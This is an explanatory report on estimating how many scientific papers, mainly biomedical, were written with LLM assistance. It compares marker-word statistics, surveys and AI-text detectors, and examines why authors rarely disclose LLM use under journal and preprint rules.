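For each word, the team measured q, the share of documents that contain it at least once. They fitted a straight line to the monthly values from 2018 to 2022, before LLMs were in wide use, and extended it to 2025. The extended line gives p, the share of documents that would contain the word if nobody used an LLM.

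In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", while the line predicted 33%. Out of 1,000 abstracts, that is 500 instead of 330. The extra 170 suggest that LLMs helped with at least 17% of abstracts. That figure leaves out any LLM help with the 330 abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway, because the word can't be used to detect it there. Of the other 670, 170 gained the word, which is about 25%. If LLM help was equally common in both groups, then at least 25% of all abstracts had it.

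The general formula starts from a mixture. If β is the share of LLM-assisted documents and r is the share of those documents that contain the word, then

q = (1 − β)p + βr, so β = (q − p)/(r − p).

Nobody can observe r, but it can't be more than 1. Setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible β:

β ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p) = 0.17/0.67 ≈ 0.25.

The true share would be 25% only if every LLM-assisted abstract contained the word "these". Many don't, so the true share is higher. To estimate it more closely, the team counted documents that contain at least one word from a large set. Almost every LLM-assisted document will contain one, so r is close to 1.

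Suppose that LLMs helped with half of all papers, and that each of 20 marker words appears in 4% of unassisted papers and 20% of assisted ones, independently of the others. One word alone gives a lower bound of only 8% on the share of assisted papers. With all 20, 56% of unassisted papers and 99% of assisted papers contain at least one, and the bound rises to 49%. But with 200 such words, nearly every paper would contain at least one even without an LLM, leaving almost no difference to measure.

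The team therefore tried 19 sets, each containing every marker word rarer than a given cutoff. They discarded sets with standard errors above 2.5 percentage points and kept the highest remaining estimate. In a simulation with 100,000 artificial documents and 500 words, this procedure came within two points of the true share at every level from 0% to 100%. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, including the choice of the highest estimate, but the simulation could not test the extended line because the team supplied the human word frequencies directly.

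### Results for biomedical papers

Kobak's team analyzed 1,194,287 papers from PubMed Central, an open-access archive run by the US National Library of Medicine. All were in English, dated from 2017 to 2025, and had the usual Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion sections. The estimated share with LLM-assisted writing was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. The December figure means that papers with none of the chosen marker words were about a ninth as common as expected from the earlier trend.

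A paper counts as LLM-assisted if an LLM helped with any part of it, so longer texts have more chances to count. To compare sections fairly, the team repeated the analysis on random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract. These are the estimates for December 2025:

| Part of the paper | Entire text | 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
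| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| All four sections together | 89% | 40% |

The gap between 89% and 40% suggests that many authors used an LLM for only part of the paper. But the 40% may be somewhat low, because a short passage may contain no marker word even if an LLM helped with it.

The estimates for 2025 differ widely between countries. They are 85% in South Korea, 82% in China and 39% in the United States. The UK has the lowest, at 28%, with a standard error of 7 points. The combined estimate is 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for all others. Some country estimates may be too low, because the team used one set of words for every country instead of choosing the best set for each.

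These differences also matter because the formula assumes that LLM users would otherwise have used the marker words as often as everyone else. Before ChatGPT, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one marker word, against 79% of papers from elsewhere. Authors who now use LLMs the most therefore probably used these words the least, which can make the overall estimate too high. Suppose that 80% of papers would contain a marker word without LLMs and 95% now do. The formula gives 0.15/0.20, or 75%. But if LLM users would have included a marker word in only 75% of their papers, and now do so in all of them, the true share is 0.15/0.25, or 60%.

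The actual error is probably smaller than in this example. Averaging the estimates for the two groups of countries, weighted by their number of papers, gives about 61%, while the same words give 68% for the whole collection. Papers with no recorded country could account for part of that difference.

Preprints from bioRxiv and three other servers made up only 1.8% of the collection, so the 89% is not an estimate for bioRxiv. The share on bioRxiv is probably lower, because its authors come from a different mix of countries. PubMed Central had nearly four times as many papers from China as from the UK, but British papers outnumbered Chinese ones in the 2022 to 2024 bioRxiv sample used in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). If half of bioRxiv's preprints came from mainly English-speaking countries, Kobak's 2025 estimates for the two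 groups would average about 55%.

### Why earlier estimates were lower

In 2025, Kobak and another group of colleagues estimated that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 were written with the help of LLMs. That study reported the gap q − p, which is always smaller than the bound in the new study. The new method gives 31% for 2024 abstracts and 52% for full papers. According to the Chinese news report *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), Kobak at first suspected the team had made a mistake, but became convinced after repeated checks.

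Liang and colleagues estimated a different quantity, the share of sentences that an LLM had substantially modified. They took paragraphs from before ChatGPT and had an LLM outline each one, then write a new paragraph from the outline. This gave them word frequencies for human and LLM versions of the same content. They then found the mixture of the two that best fitted each month's papers. When they tested the method on mixtures with known shares, the error was always below 3.5 percentage points.

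United Nations University's *Adoption and Detection Overview* lists the study's results for September 2024 and gives 10.3% for "biomedical sciences". This appears to be the figure for bioRxiv abstracts, since bioRxiv is the only one of the study's seven collections that the list doesn't name. The estimate is a share of sentences, which can correspond to very different shares of papers. If every abstract has ten sentences and LLMs modified 10% of all sentences, they could have rewritten one abstract in ten completely or changed one sentence in every abstract. Light editing has little effect on the estimate. When Liang and colleagues had an LLM proofread a set of abstracts, it rose by only about one percentage point.

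Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists*, applied a similar approach to more than two million PubMed Central papers. They estimated that by 2024 LLMs had generated 20% of sentences in papers from non-English-speaking countries and 17% in papers from English-speaking ones. But their method also gave estimates of 4% and 6% for the period before ChatGPT, so the real shares were probably a few points lower.

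A 2026 study by Kyle Siler of the University of Toronto came closer to Kobak's result, estimating that 57% of papers in 2025 used LLMs. As Kobak's team describes it, Siler compared how many marker words papers had per 1,000 words before and after ChatGPT, and measured how far the two distributions overlapped. This method misses some LLM use because it treats the rates for human and LLM-assisted papers as if they never overlapped, when an LLM-assisted paper with few marker words can have the same rate as one by a person who happens to like those words.

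| What the estimate counts | Estimate for 2024 | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in bioRxiv abstracts, September | 10.3% | Liang and colleagues |
| PubMed abstracts, as a lower bound | 13.5% | Kobak, 2025 |
| Sentences in PubMed Central papers | 17–20% | Liu and colleagues |
| PubMed Central abstracts | 31% | Kobak, 2026 |
| Papers from four publishers | 36% | Siler |
| Full PubMed Central papers | 52% | Kobak, 2026 |

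### The missing baseline

Any estimate of LLM use based on word counts depends on knowing how people would write now if LLMs didn't exist, which nobody has been able to observe since November 2022. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, examine this problem using 207,111 astronomy papers. They point out that more data wouldn't solve it, because with so many papers the current word frequencies are already known almost exactly. The uncertainty is about what those frequencies would have been without LLMs.

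They tried three assumptions about how human vocabulary changed after 2020. If it kept changing at its earlier rate, 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 had LLM-assisted writing, give or take 8 points. If it stopped changing, the share was about 80%. If it changed only as much as the use of neutral words such as "galaxy" did, the share was in between. The first estimate is the lowest because marker words were already becoming more common before 2020, so that assumption attributes more of the later rise to people.

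Saad and Ting treat 54% as the cautious choice, but even that might be too high. People who read a lot of LLM-written prose may pick up its vocabulary, so human use of the marker words could have risen faster than the old trend. The estimate never fell below 36% in the variants they tried, which also changed other parts of the method.

An error in the baseline matters more when the marker words were already common. Kobak's 37% estimate for mainly English-speaking countries is especially sensitive because about 94% of their papers would be expected to contain one of the words even without LLM use. If the true baseline were one percentage point higher, the estimate would fall to roughly 25%, and if it were one point lower, the estimate would rise to roughly 45%. The same error would change the 72% estimate for other countries by less than two points.

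Saad and Ting also applied Kobak's method to the astronomy papers they studied. The marker words gave an estimate of 47% LLM use for 2025, but ten neutral words, including "galaxy" and "redshift", gave 51%, although there is no reason to expect LLMs to favor them. The estimates are distorted because astronomy papers have become longer, from a median of about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. A word that occurs on average once in every 5,000 words will appear in about 59% of papers with 4,500 words and 72% of papers with 6,400. If the extended line didn't account for any of this growth, the formula would give 32% LLM use where there was none.

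Longer papers could also have inflated the 89% for biomedicine, but they can't explain the results for 255-word passages. A paper counts as LLM-assisted if any passage in it is, so if an LLM helped with 68% of Discussion passages in December 2025, it helped with at least 68% of the papers. That lower bound still depends on the baseline.

Saad and Ting avoid the length problem by counting how often marker words occur relative to the length of each paper. Their model also allows for the words to become less common as authors learn to avoid them. They estimate that LLM-assisted papers used marker words 3.5 times as often as other papers in early 2023, but only 1.5 times as often by 2026. "Delve" peaked in 2024, while "underscore" was still rising in 2026. If the share of LLM-assisted papers rose from 40% to 90% over that period, marker words would go from 2.0 times their rate in papers written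 without LLMs to 1.45 times. Anyone who still assumed a factor of 3.5 in 2026 would conclude that only 18% of papers were LLM-assisted.

Marker words could become less common because fewer authors use LLMs or because LLM-assisted text contains fewer of them. To tell these apart, the model uses 392 papers whose authors say they used an LLM. This also assumes that these papers contain as many marker words as papers by LLM users who don't disclose it. The estimate for 2025 would rise by 22 percentage points if the disclosing papers contained twice as many, and fall by 4 if they contained half as many.

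A journal editor who blogs as telescoper objects in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (2026) that language was changing long before LLMs, and proposes comparing 2006–2010 with 2011–2015. Saad and Ting allow for ordinary change by extending the trend from before 2020, but the proposed comparison would still be useful because it would show how far such a trend can go wrong within a few years without LLMs. The COVID-19 pandemic, another large disruption, provides some evidence. Kobak's 2025 study found that LLMs had changed scientific writing more than the pandemic did, according to Scimex's *AI Chatbots might be helping to write more than 1 in 10*.

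Kobak's team discussed the baseline problem in their August paper, a month before the astronomy study appeared. They accept that extending the baseline becomes harder to justify each year. They also note that some people may copy the style of LLMs while others deliberately avoid it, and that it isn't clear which effect is stronger. They expect both effects to be smaller and slower than that of LLMs editing papers directly, and cite surveys as an independent check.

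### Comparing the estimates with surveys

The surveys that Kobak's team collected show a similar rise. In three surveys from 2023, between 20% and 22% of researchers reported using LLMs to write or refine text, close to the estimate of 19% of papers for that year. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers in spring 2024, 28% had used one to edit a paper. In another, of 816 researchers from late 2023 to early 2024, 43% used LLMs directly in writing. The publisher Wiley found in mid-2025 that more than 70% of respondents used them for writing assistance, including copyediting and translation. Kobak's estimate for 2025 was 77% of papers.

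The agreement is less precise than it looks, because surveys count people while Kobak's method counts papers. If 30% of researchers write with LLMs, two people write each paper, and each person's choice is independent, 51% of papers will be written with an LLM's help, which is almost exactly the estimate for 2024. If 70% of researchers write with LLMs, the same calculation gives 91%, well above the estimate for 2025. Co-authors may well have similar habits, which would lower the figure, and the number of people who write varies from paper to paper.

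Wiley's result is also based on only a few hundred answers, some from people in healthcare and other jobs outside academia, and respondents may not admit to everything they do. So the surveys can't show whether the true share of papers in 2025 was 60% or 85%, but they make it hard to believe that it was only 15%.

### What AI-text detectors find

Most AI-text detectors are neural networks trained on examples of human and LLM writing. The detector gives each passage a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold means wrongly flagging fewer human passages but missing more LLM text.

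The available results for bioRxiv are fairly old. Kobak's review of earlier work includes one estimate of 13% for abstracts on arXiv and bioRxiv combined in August 2023, from researchers who trained their own detector. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the abstracts of 221,000 bioRxiv preprints up to June 2024. They used word frequencies to identify authors who had started using LLMs, and found that these authors then posted about 53% more preprints than similar authors who hadn't. The researchers warn that their method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit LLM output.

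A more recent detector study, posted on bioRxiv, covers journal articles rather than preprints. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, the biologist Richard She ran a commercial detector called Pangram on papers from 13 biomedical journals, leaving out the methods sections. Pangram flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of papers from 2025 and in none of 1,000 papers from 2021. Six of 5,077 papers seemed to be written entirely by an LLM. Pangram flagged 32% of papers from South Korea, 26% from China and 7.4% from the United States, differences similar to those Kobak found.

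Pangram was also tested on text known to come from an LLM. For each of ten papers from 2021, LLMs wrote a replacement for a removed section, using the rest of the paper. Pangram caught every replacement by three leading models. With ChatGPT 5.1, which had just been released, it flagged seven of ten abstracts, eight of ten introductions and nine of ten discussions as fully AI-generated. Detectors may therefore undercount LLM text for a while after each new model appears.

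In a July 2026 analysis, Epoch AI tested Pangram and two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The human text was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before ChatGPT. Three LLMs then wrote some passages from only a short, ordinary request, and others imitating a particular author's style after seeing five of that author's passages.

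| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Human scientific writing, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| LLM, ordinary request, missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| LLM, imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| LLM, imitating a scientist, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

These results suggest that a flag is usually right, but the absence of one is weaker evidence. Even a detector that flagged none of the 165 human scientific passages could still have a true false-positive rate of nearly 2%. She's 1,000 papers from 2021 are stronger evidence that Pangram rarely flags human biomedical writing. Epoch AI also tested only text written entirely by a person or entirely by an LLM. Biologists often edit an LLM's draft or ask an LLM to revise their own, and the test doesn't show how detectors handle such mixed text.

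Very short passages are harder to judge. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) describes an audit of the same three products and an open-source detector. According to Chicago Booth, the commercial products performed reasonably well on medium and long texts but lost accuracy below 50 words. They could therefore easily miss an LLM's changes to a sentence here and there.

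Most of the difference between She's 12.4% and Kobak's 77% for 2025 is probably because the two methods count different things. Pangram looks for passages that read as if an LLM wrote them, while a marker word can come from an LLM that only polished a sentence. She's sample also included highly selective journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*, where Pangram flagged very few papers. Missed passages can't explain most of the difference, because even if Pangram missed a quarter of the papers with LLM-written passages, the true share would be only about 17%.

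Results from the same detector vary widely with the choice of papers. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that the American Association for Cancer Research used Pangram on 46,500 abstracts from manuscripts submitted to its ten journals between 2021 and 2024. Pangram flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024, whereas She found almost no LLM text in papers published that year. Publication delays probably explain some of the gap. Editors also reject many submissions, and authors may rewrite an LLM's text before publication. The size of the gap is still a reason not to apply either figure to bioRxiv.

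### How much help, and with what

Neither word counts nor detectors can measure how much an LLM contributed to a paper. Andrew Gray of University College London says in the report by 王 that current tools can't distinguish a text that an LLM wrote from one in which it only corrected the grammar. Analyzing short passages can show how much of a paper contains LLM-assisted writing, but not who came up with the argument, since an author may have dictated every idea in a Discussion section to an LLM or asked it what the results meant.

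These methods also miss LLM use outside the writing, such as for the hypothetical antibiotic group's analysis script. The share of papers that used an LLM may therefore be higher than the share with LLM-assisted writing.

In mathematics, a text-based estimate was lower than the share of preprints that acknowledged using AI. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested a detector for mathematical text on one proof from each paper in an arXiv sample, with a threshold so high that it wrongly flagged only 0.008% of proofs from before ChatGPT. The detector flagged 17.6% of proofs from August 2026, while Abrishami found that 25% of that month's mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI. The gap may exist partly because the samples differ and a single proof is only part of a paper, but mathematicians can also use AI to search for a proof or check one and then write it up themselves.

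## Why much use goes unacknowledged

Comparing acknowledgments with the word counts gives a first idea of how much LLM use biologists don't acknowledge. The reporting rate is the share of papers that acknowledge using an LLM divided by the share that used one. If the 89% that Kobak estimated for biomedical papers in December 2025 also held for biology preprints, Abrishami's 17% would mean a reporting rate of about 19%. With Kobak's 2025 estimate of 37% for mainly English-speaking countries, the rate would be about 46%.

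Both figures only approximate the reporting rate, because each divides numbers from two different sets of papers. Kobak's are nearly all journal articles, while Epoch AI counted preprints. Dividing by the rough estimate of 55% for bioRxiv, which allows for its different mix of countries, would give a reporting rate of 31%. Kobak's papers also end in December 2025, ten months before Epoch AI published its count. If more biologists have begun writing with LLMs since then, the real rate is lower than these divisions suggest.

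The divisions also compare different kinds of use. Kobak estimates how often LLMs helped with writing, while an acknowledgment can be about anything an LLM did. Suppose LLMs helped write 890 of 1,000 preprints, and 60 of the 170 acknowledgments mention only analysis code. Then 110 of the 890 papers acknowledge help with writing, a reporting rate of 12% instead of 19%.

If 17% of preprints really do acknowledge using an LLM, the reporting rate, meaning the share of LLM-assisted preprints that acknowledge it, is at least 17%, even if every preprint used one. Most studies of journals have found much lower rates.

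### Direct studies of disclosure

In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (2025, published in *PNAS* in 2026), He and Bu compared the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals with the wording of 5.2 million papers from 2021 to mid-2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, and only 27 banned it. He and Bu estimated how much of the text came from LLMs by applying the mixture method of Liang and colleagues to the adjectives in the abstracts. The estimated share grew about equally fast in journals with and without a policy.

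They then looked for disclosures in the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. A keyword search picked out passages about AI, and an LLM judged whether the authors were disclosing help with writing. Only 76 papers (0.1%) did so in their methods or acknowledgments. The share reached 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, when the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times as high, or roughly 17%. (The match with Abrishami's figure is a coincidence.)

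He and Bu describe this ratio as one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use, but it is approximate. The estimate is a share of text and barely picks up light editing, so there could be well over 40 users for each disclosure. There could also be fewer, since some journals want the disclosure in a separate section before the references, where the search may have missed it.

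In a letter to *PNAS*, Y. Wang objected that snapshots of journal policies can't establish that the policies failed. The researchers, He and Bu, did not know when each journal adopted its rule, and papers from early 2025 may have been submitted before the rule existed. In *Reply to Wang*, He and Bu (2026) accept this and say they weren't estimating the effect of any particular policy. They also agree that they missed disclosures in cover letters and submission forms, but argue that these do nothing for public transparency because readers never see them. Wang is right that the data can't show what the policies caused, but public disclosure was rare regardless of when the rules began, and there is little sign that a policy made it more likely. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and those journals published two-thirds of the 76 disclosures.

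Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared detection and disclosure paper by paper in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*. They ran the detector Originality.ai on 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published between January 2022 and March 2025, and searched the acknowledgments for the names of LLMs. The detector flagged 195 articles as more than 10% AI-generated. Six of these (3.1%) disclosed LLM help with the writing, as did nine of the other articles.

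The detector caught only 40% of the articles that disclosed LLM use. This doesn't bias the 3.1% reporting rate if it also caught 40% of the articles that used an LLM without disclosing it. False alarms would make the rate too low. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of all the articles, about 73 of the 195 flags were mistakes, and the reporting rate was closer to 5%.

Authors seem to tell editors more than they tell readers. The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a manuscript to its journals, but fewer than 25% did so, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). In the first half of 2025, the association's detector flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of submissions.

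*How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarizes two research letters in *JAMA* on how often authors disclose AI use to two large medical publishers. Authors disclosed it in 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between August 2023 and October 2025, and the share rose from 1.7% to 6.0% over that period. At BMJ Group's journals, authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of more than 25,000 manuscripts from April to November 2024, and the share rose from 4.5% in April to 7.3% in October.

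The BMJ rule covers any use of AI, but most disclosures were about prose. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, an earlier report of the results by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, found that 87% of the 1,431 manuscripts disclosing AI use mentioned improving the writing, while only 15 mentioned writing code. It contrasts the 5.7% disclosure rate with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their research. Surveys count people rather than manuscripts, but this could hardly explain the whole difference.

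Two of these studies cover *JAMA Network Open*, and their results differ widely. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues), an earlier version of the JAMA analysis, found that 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to that journal between September 2023 and May 2025 declared AI use. Wolfrath and colleagues found a disclosure in 0.2% of its published articles. Their study period began long before the rule, but even if all 15 disclosures were in the most recent third of the articles, the share in that third would be only 0.6%. They also left out uses other than writing and didn't search for products such as Grammarly. Some authors may have told the journal about their AI use without disclosing it in the paper.

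The closest comparison with bioRxiv is medRxiv, its sister server for medicine. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, searched medRxiv preprints for statements that the authors had used generative AI to prepare the manuscript. The share of preprints with such a statement rose from 0.5% in 2023 to 1.2% in 2024 and 3.6% in 2025. About 20% of the matches were not real declarations, but the search also missed 18% of the real ones, so the two errors nearly cancel.

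Czuma mainly studied the em-dash, a long dash that many people associate with LLM writing. Before ChatGPT, 4% of Discussion sections on medRxiv contained one. In 2025 the figure was 32% for preprints that declared AI use and 20% for the rest. If hidden LLM use produced as many em-dashes as declared use, and people's own punctuation had not changed, LLMs must have helped with about (20 − 4)/(32 − 4), or 57%, of the preprints without a declaration. That would put the reporting rate for writing at only about 6%. The assumptions are rough, but the estimates of use and disclosure come from the same papers.

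| Study | Papers | What counts as disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Published since 2023 | Help with writing, in the paper | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | *JAMA Network Open*, 2022 to March 2025 | Help with writing, in the acknowledgments | 0.2% |
| Czuma | medRxiv preprints, 2025 | Help with the manuscript, in the preprint | 3.6% |
| JAMA Network letter | Submissions, August 2023 to October 2025 | Answer to a required question | 3.3% |
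| BMJ Group letter | Submissions, April to November 2024 | Answer to a required question | 5.7% |
| Abrishami | Biology preprints, reported October 2026 | Any LLM use, in the preprint | 17% |

Abrishami's figure is the highest partly because it is the newest. If the medRxiv share tripled again in 2026, as it did in 2025, it would be about 11%. Abrishami also uses a broader definition than the three other studies of public text, which count only help with the manuscript, and biologists may have much more analysis code to disclose than doctors who write up patient data. The JAMA and BMJ studies, however, used submission records, which include what authors tell editors privately. With the same access, Epoch AI would probably have found an even higher share.

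### The rules authors face

Biologists who post on bioRxiv do not seem to break any rule by not disclosing that they used an LLM. The approach openRxiv set out on October 20, 2026, ten days before Epoch AI's finding, does not require authors to disclose AI use. Authors who use AI must contribute intellectually to the interpretation of their work, and staff may decline a preprint whose discussion or conclusions are entirely AI-generated. openRxiv says it does not aim to penalize AI use, and mentions that AI is valuable to authors who aren't native English speakers.

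Most journals require authors to disclose AI use. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 96 of 100 neurology journals require disclosure at submission, and 93 permit AI-assisted writing. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* examined 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals. Twenty-nine had an AI policy, and 28 of those required disclosure, but the required location varied. Eleven specified the methods and four a separate section, while others specified a cover letter, several places or no particular place. The publisher Longwoods, which follows the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, tells authors in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology* to describe their use in both the cover letter and the submitted work.

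Many disclosure rules exempt language editing. Nearly all of the 13 biomedical journals in the detector study require disclosure only for uses beyond minor copy editing. AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025), which apply to conference abstracts, let authors use AI to revise or translate their own text. Authors must add a disclosure sentence if AI produced new text, and describe in the methods any use of AI in the study itself.

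A hypothetical antibiotic research group used an LLM to write its analysis script, draft its introduction and correct its English. Under a rule like the AACR's, the group would disclose the script and the introduction but not the corrections. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* would expect it to disclose all three. On bioRxiv, the group could leave out all of them. Three teams that used LLMs in the same way could therefore post preprints with very different acknowledgments, depending on which policy they followed.

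Journal rules can still affect preprints, because biologists often post the same manuscript that they send to a journal. He and Bu found that nearly 800 more journals required disclosure by October 2025, which raised the share of journals with such a rule from about 70% to 85%. Suppose biologists use an LLM for 600 of 1,000 preprints, and acknowledge it in 40% of those they send to a journal with a rule and 10% of the rest. The extra rules would then raise the share of all preprints that acknowledge LLM use from 18.6% to 21.3%, even though LLM use stayed the same.

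The 40% and 10% are invented, and a rule on a journal's website may make much less difference. A question that authors must answer before submitting is harder to overlook. If such questions prompted 60% of the authors under a rule to acknowledge their LLM use in the manuscript, the share would be 31.5%. Several mathematicians replied to De Bie's emails by promising to add a statement, which suggests that asking can work. But if authors only tick a box on a form, the text of the preprint stays the same, so a count like Abrishami's won't change.

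### Why authors say nothing

Stigma is the most discussed explanation. He and Bu suggest that authors fear stricter scrutiny or damage to their reputation, and Times Higher Education put this explanation in its headline, *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). He and Bu didn't test the idea, although they cite research reporting that disclosing AI use erodes trust. She also blames stigma without measuring it.

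In the JAMA Network data, manuscripts that editors rejected before peer review, or that authors withdrew before it, were more likely to disclose AI use than manuscripts that editors accepted or sent back for revision. This seems to support authors' fears, but it doesn't show that editors penalize disclosure. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, found that AACR journals also rejected manuscripts with AI-generated text more often before review, and they identified that text with a detector, not from disclosures. LLM-assisted manuscripts may therefore do worse whether or not their authors disclose the AI use, for instance because weaker manuscripts are more likely to contain AI text.

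AlFayyad and colleagues found no link between a journal's acceptance rate and disclosure. If fear of rejection were the main reason for not disclosing, disclosure should be rarest at the journals that reject the most. The finding is fairly weak evidence against that explanation, because authors who aim for selective journals may differ in other ways, and it doesn't rule out embarrassment in front of colleagues.

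Authors may also not know what they have to disclose. *Six misconceptions about large language models* notes that leading publishers differ on what counts as "AI use". A reader of the Times Higher Education article, who uses voice recognition software because of a disability, points out that this software and spellcheckers are also forms of AI. The BMJ disclosures show that authors differ on what to report. About 13% named writing assistants, mainly Grammarly, which many other authors probably use without thinking of it as AI.

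In *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, a letter to *JAMA*, Mahajan asks whether scientists have agreed on what appropriate AI use is. The JAMA Network researchers replied, under the same title, that authors may disagree about which uses they should disclose. But their journals' question explicitly covered help with creating or editing a manuscript. Authors who had ChatGPT rewrite their paragraphs had little reason to think they were exempt, yet only 3.3% of manuscripts disclosed any AI use. Unclear rules probably explain more of the undisclosed use of grammar checkers than of chatbots.

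Authors may also consider their use too trivial to mention. This fits what they do disclose, since correcting or refining language accounted for 68% of the uses in the JAMA letter, and many journals' exemptions encourage the same view. But it can't explain why heavy use goes undisclosed. None of the six papers that seemed to be entirely AI-generated disclosed it in the methods or acknowledgments, although the journals required it. Nearly all the articles that Wolfrath and colleagues flagged as more than 10% AI-generated also lacked a disclosure. Some of those authors may have had an LLM translate their own text, which they might consider trivial but a detector can't distinguish from new writing.

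There is little direct evidence about how often authors forget that they used an LLM. An author could easily forget that an LLM wrote a script months earlier, but a required question should remind them, and disclosure was still low at both publishers that asked one. A more likely problem is that the person who answers doesn't know what every coauthor did. A paper with more authors is more likely to have one who used an LLM, so disclosure should rise with the number of authors. AlFayyad and colleagues found instead that each additional author lowered the odds of disclosure by about 1%. Large teams may need less help with English, but the result is also consistent with submitting authors reporting mainly their own use.

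For preprints, the simplest explanation is that nobody asks authors to disclose LLM use. Authors who remember using an LLM and aren't ashamed of it may still see no reason to mention it. This would also help explain why so few medRxiv authors made a declaration in 2025. Where journals do ask, some authors must be knowingly leaving out AI use that the rules cover, though the studies can't show how many.

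### Whether disclosure should be mandatory

Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, compares undisclosed AI use to an undisclosed conflict of interest. In Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Glynn calls authors' silence a lie, rejecting He and Bu's description of it as a "cautious approach". On this view, readers are entitled to know how a paper was produced, especially since LLMs can invent references and make errors sound plausible. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA Network study, says that having to disclose AI use makes authors think at least briefly about their responsibility for the content.

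In *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (2026), a survey of the community around an astronomy journal, many respondents said authors should have to disclose which AI tools they used and for what. Several wanted journals to treat AI like any other software, with a citation and enough detail for others to reproduce the work.

The comparison with conflicts of interest is much stronger for some uses of LLMs than for others. A company's payment to an author could bias the conclusions of a whole paper, and so could an LLM that chose which data to exclude, but not one that only corrected the punctuation. Authors are responsible for every sentence whether or not they disclose anything. Glynn wants publishers to remove ambiguities from their rules, such as exemptions for "light editing", which has no clear boundaries.

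A common objection to mandatory disclosure is that it penalizes honesty. Authors who disclose LLM use may face suspicion, while those who say nothing risk little because editors usually can't prove they used one. This would most affect scientists who write in a second language, because they use LLMs more. In the JAMA Network data, corresponding authors from countries where English isn't an official language were more likely to disclose AI use.

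The suspicion may also be undeserved. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, compared papers with and without signs of LLM assistance among 69,209 articles in health informatics. The papers with such signs received no fewer citations over a fixed period after publication and appeared, on average, in journals with higher impact factors. Citations are a poor measure of quality, but the result gives editors no reason to treat LLM assistance as a sign of bad work. Feng and colleagues conclude that editors should judge papers by their accuracy and accountability.

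They still support disclosure, partly because editing can turn into analysis and developing ideas. Supporters can also reply that disclosing AI use attracts suspicion mainly because so few authors do it. If every paper had to carry a statement, as in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, an author who admitted using ChatGPT would no longer stand out. That would work only if most users told the truth, and the AACR's experience with another rule is not encouraging. Evanko and Di Natale found that AI text in peer reviews fell after the association banned it in late 2023, then started rising again.

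Critics can also argue that readers learn very little from disclosure. Suppose again that 600 of 1,000 preprints used an LLM and 170 acknowledge it. Of the 830 without an acknowledgment, 430 used one. Before opening a preprint, a reader would put the chance of LLM use at 60%, and finding no acknowledgment lowers it only to 52%. Even an explicit denial may not help much. Czuma found 57 medRxiv preprints from 2025 that declared no AI use, and 25% of their Discussion sections contained an em-dash, compared with 4% of all Discussion sections before ChatGPT. The sample is small and some people use em-dashes without an LLM, but these preprints still differ from papers written before 2023.

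Acknowledgments can also be uninformative. In the BMJ data, 31% of the manuscripts that disclosed AI use didn't name the tool. Readers also can't tell how much the AI changed from a sentence such as "we used AI to improve the manuscript". Supporters of disclosure can respond that this is a reason to demand better statements. *Disclosure is not documentation* reports that some publishers already separate routine copyediting from more substantial help and ask authors to describe its purpose. *JAMA* updated its guidance in August 2026. According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), the journal now requires specific disclosure in a fixed place in the acknowledgments.

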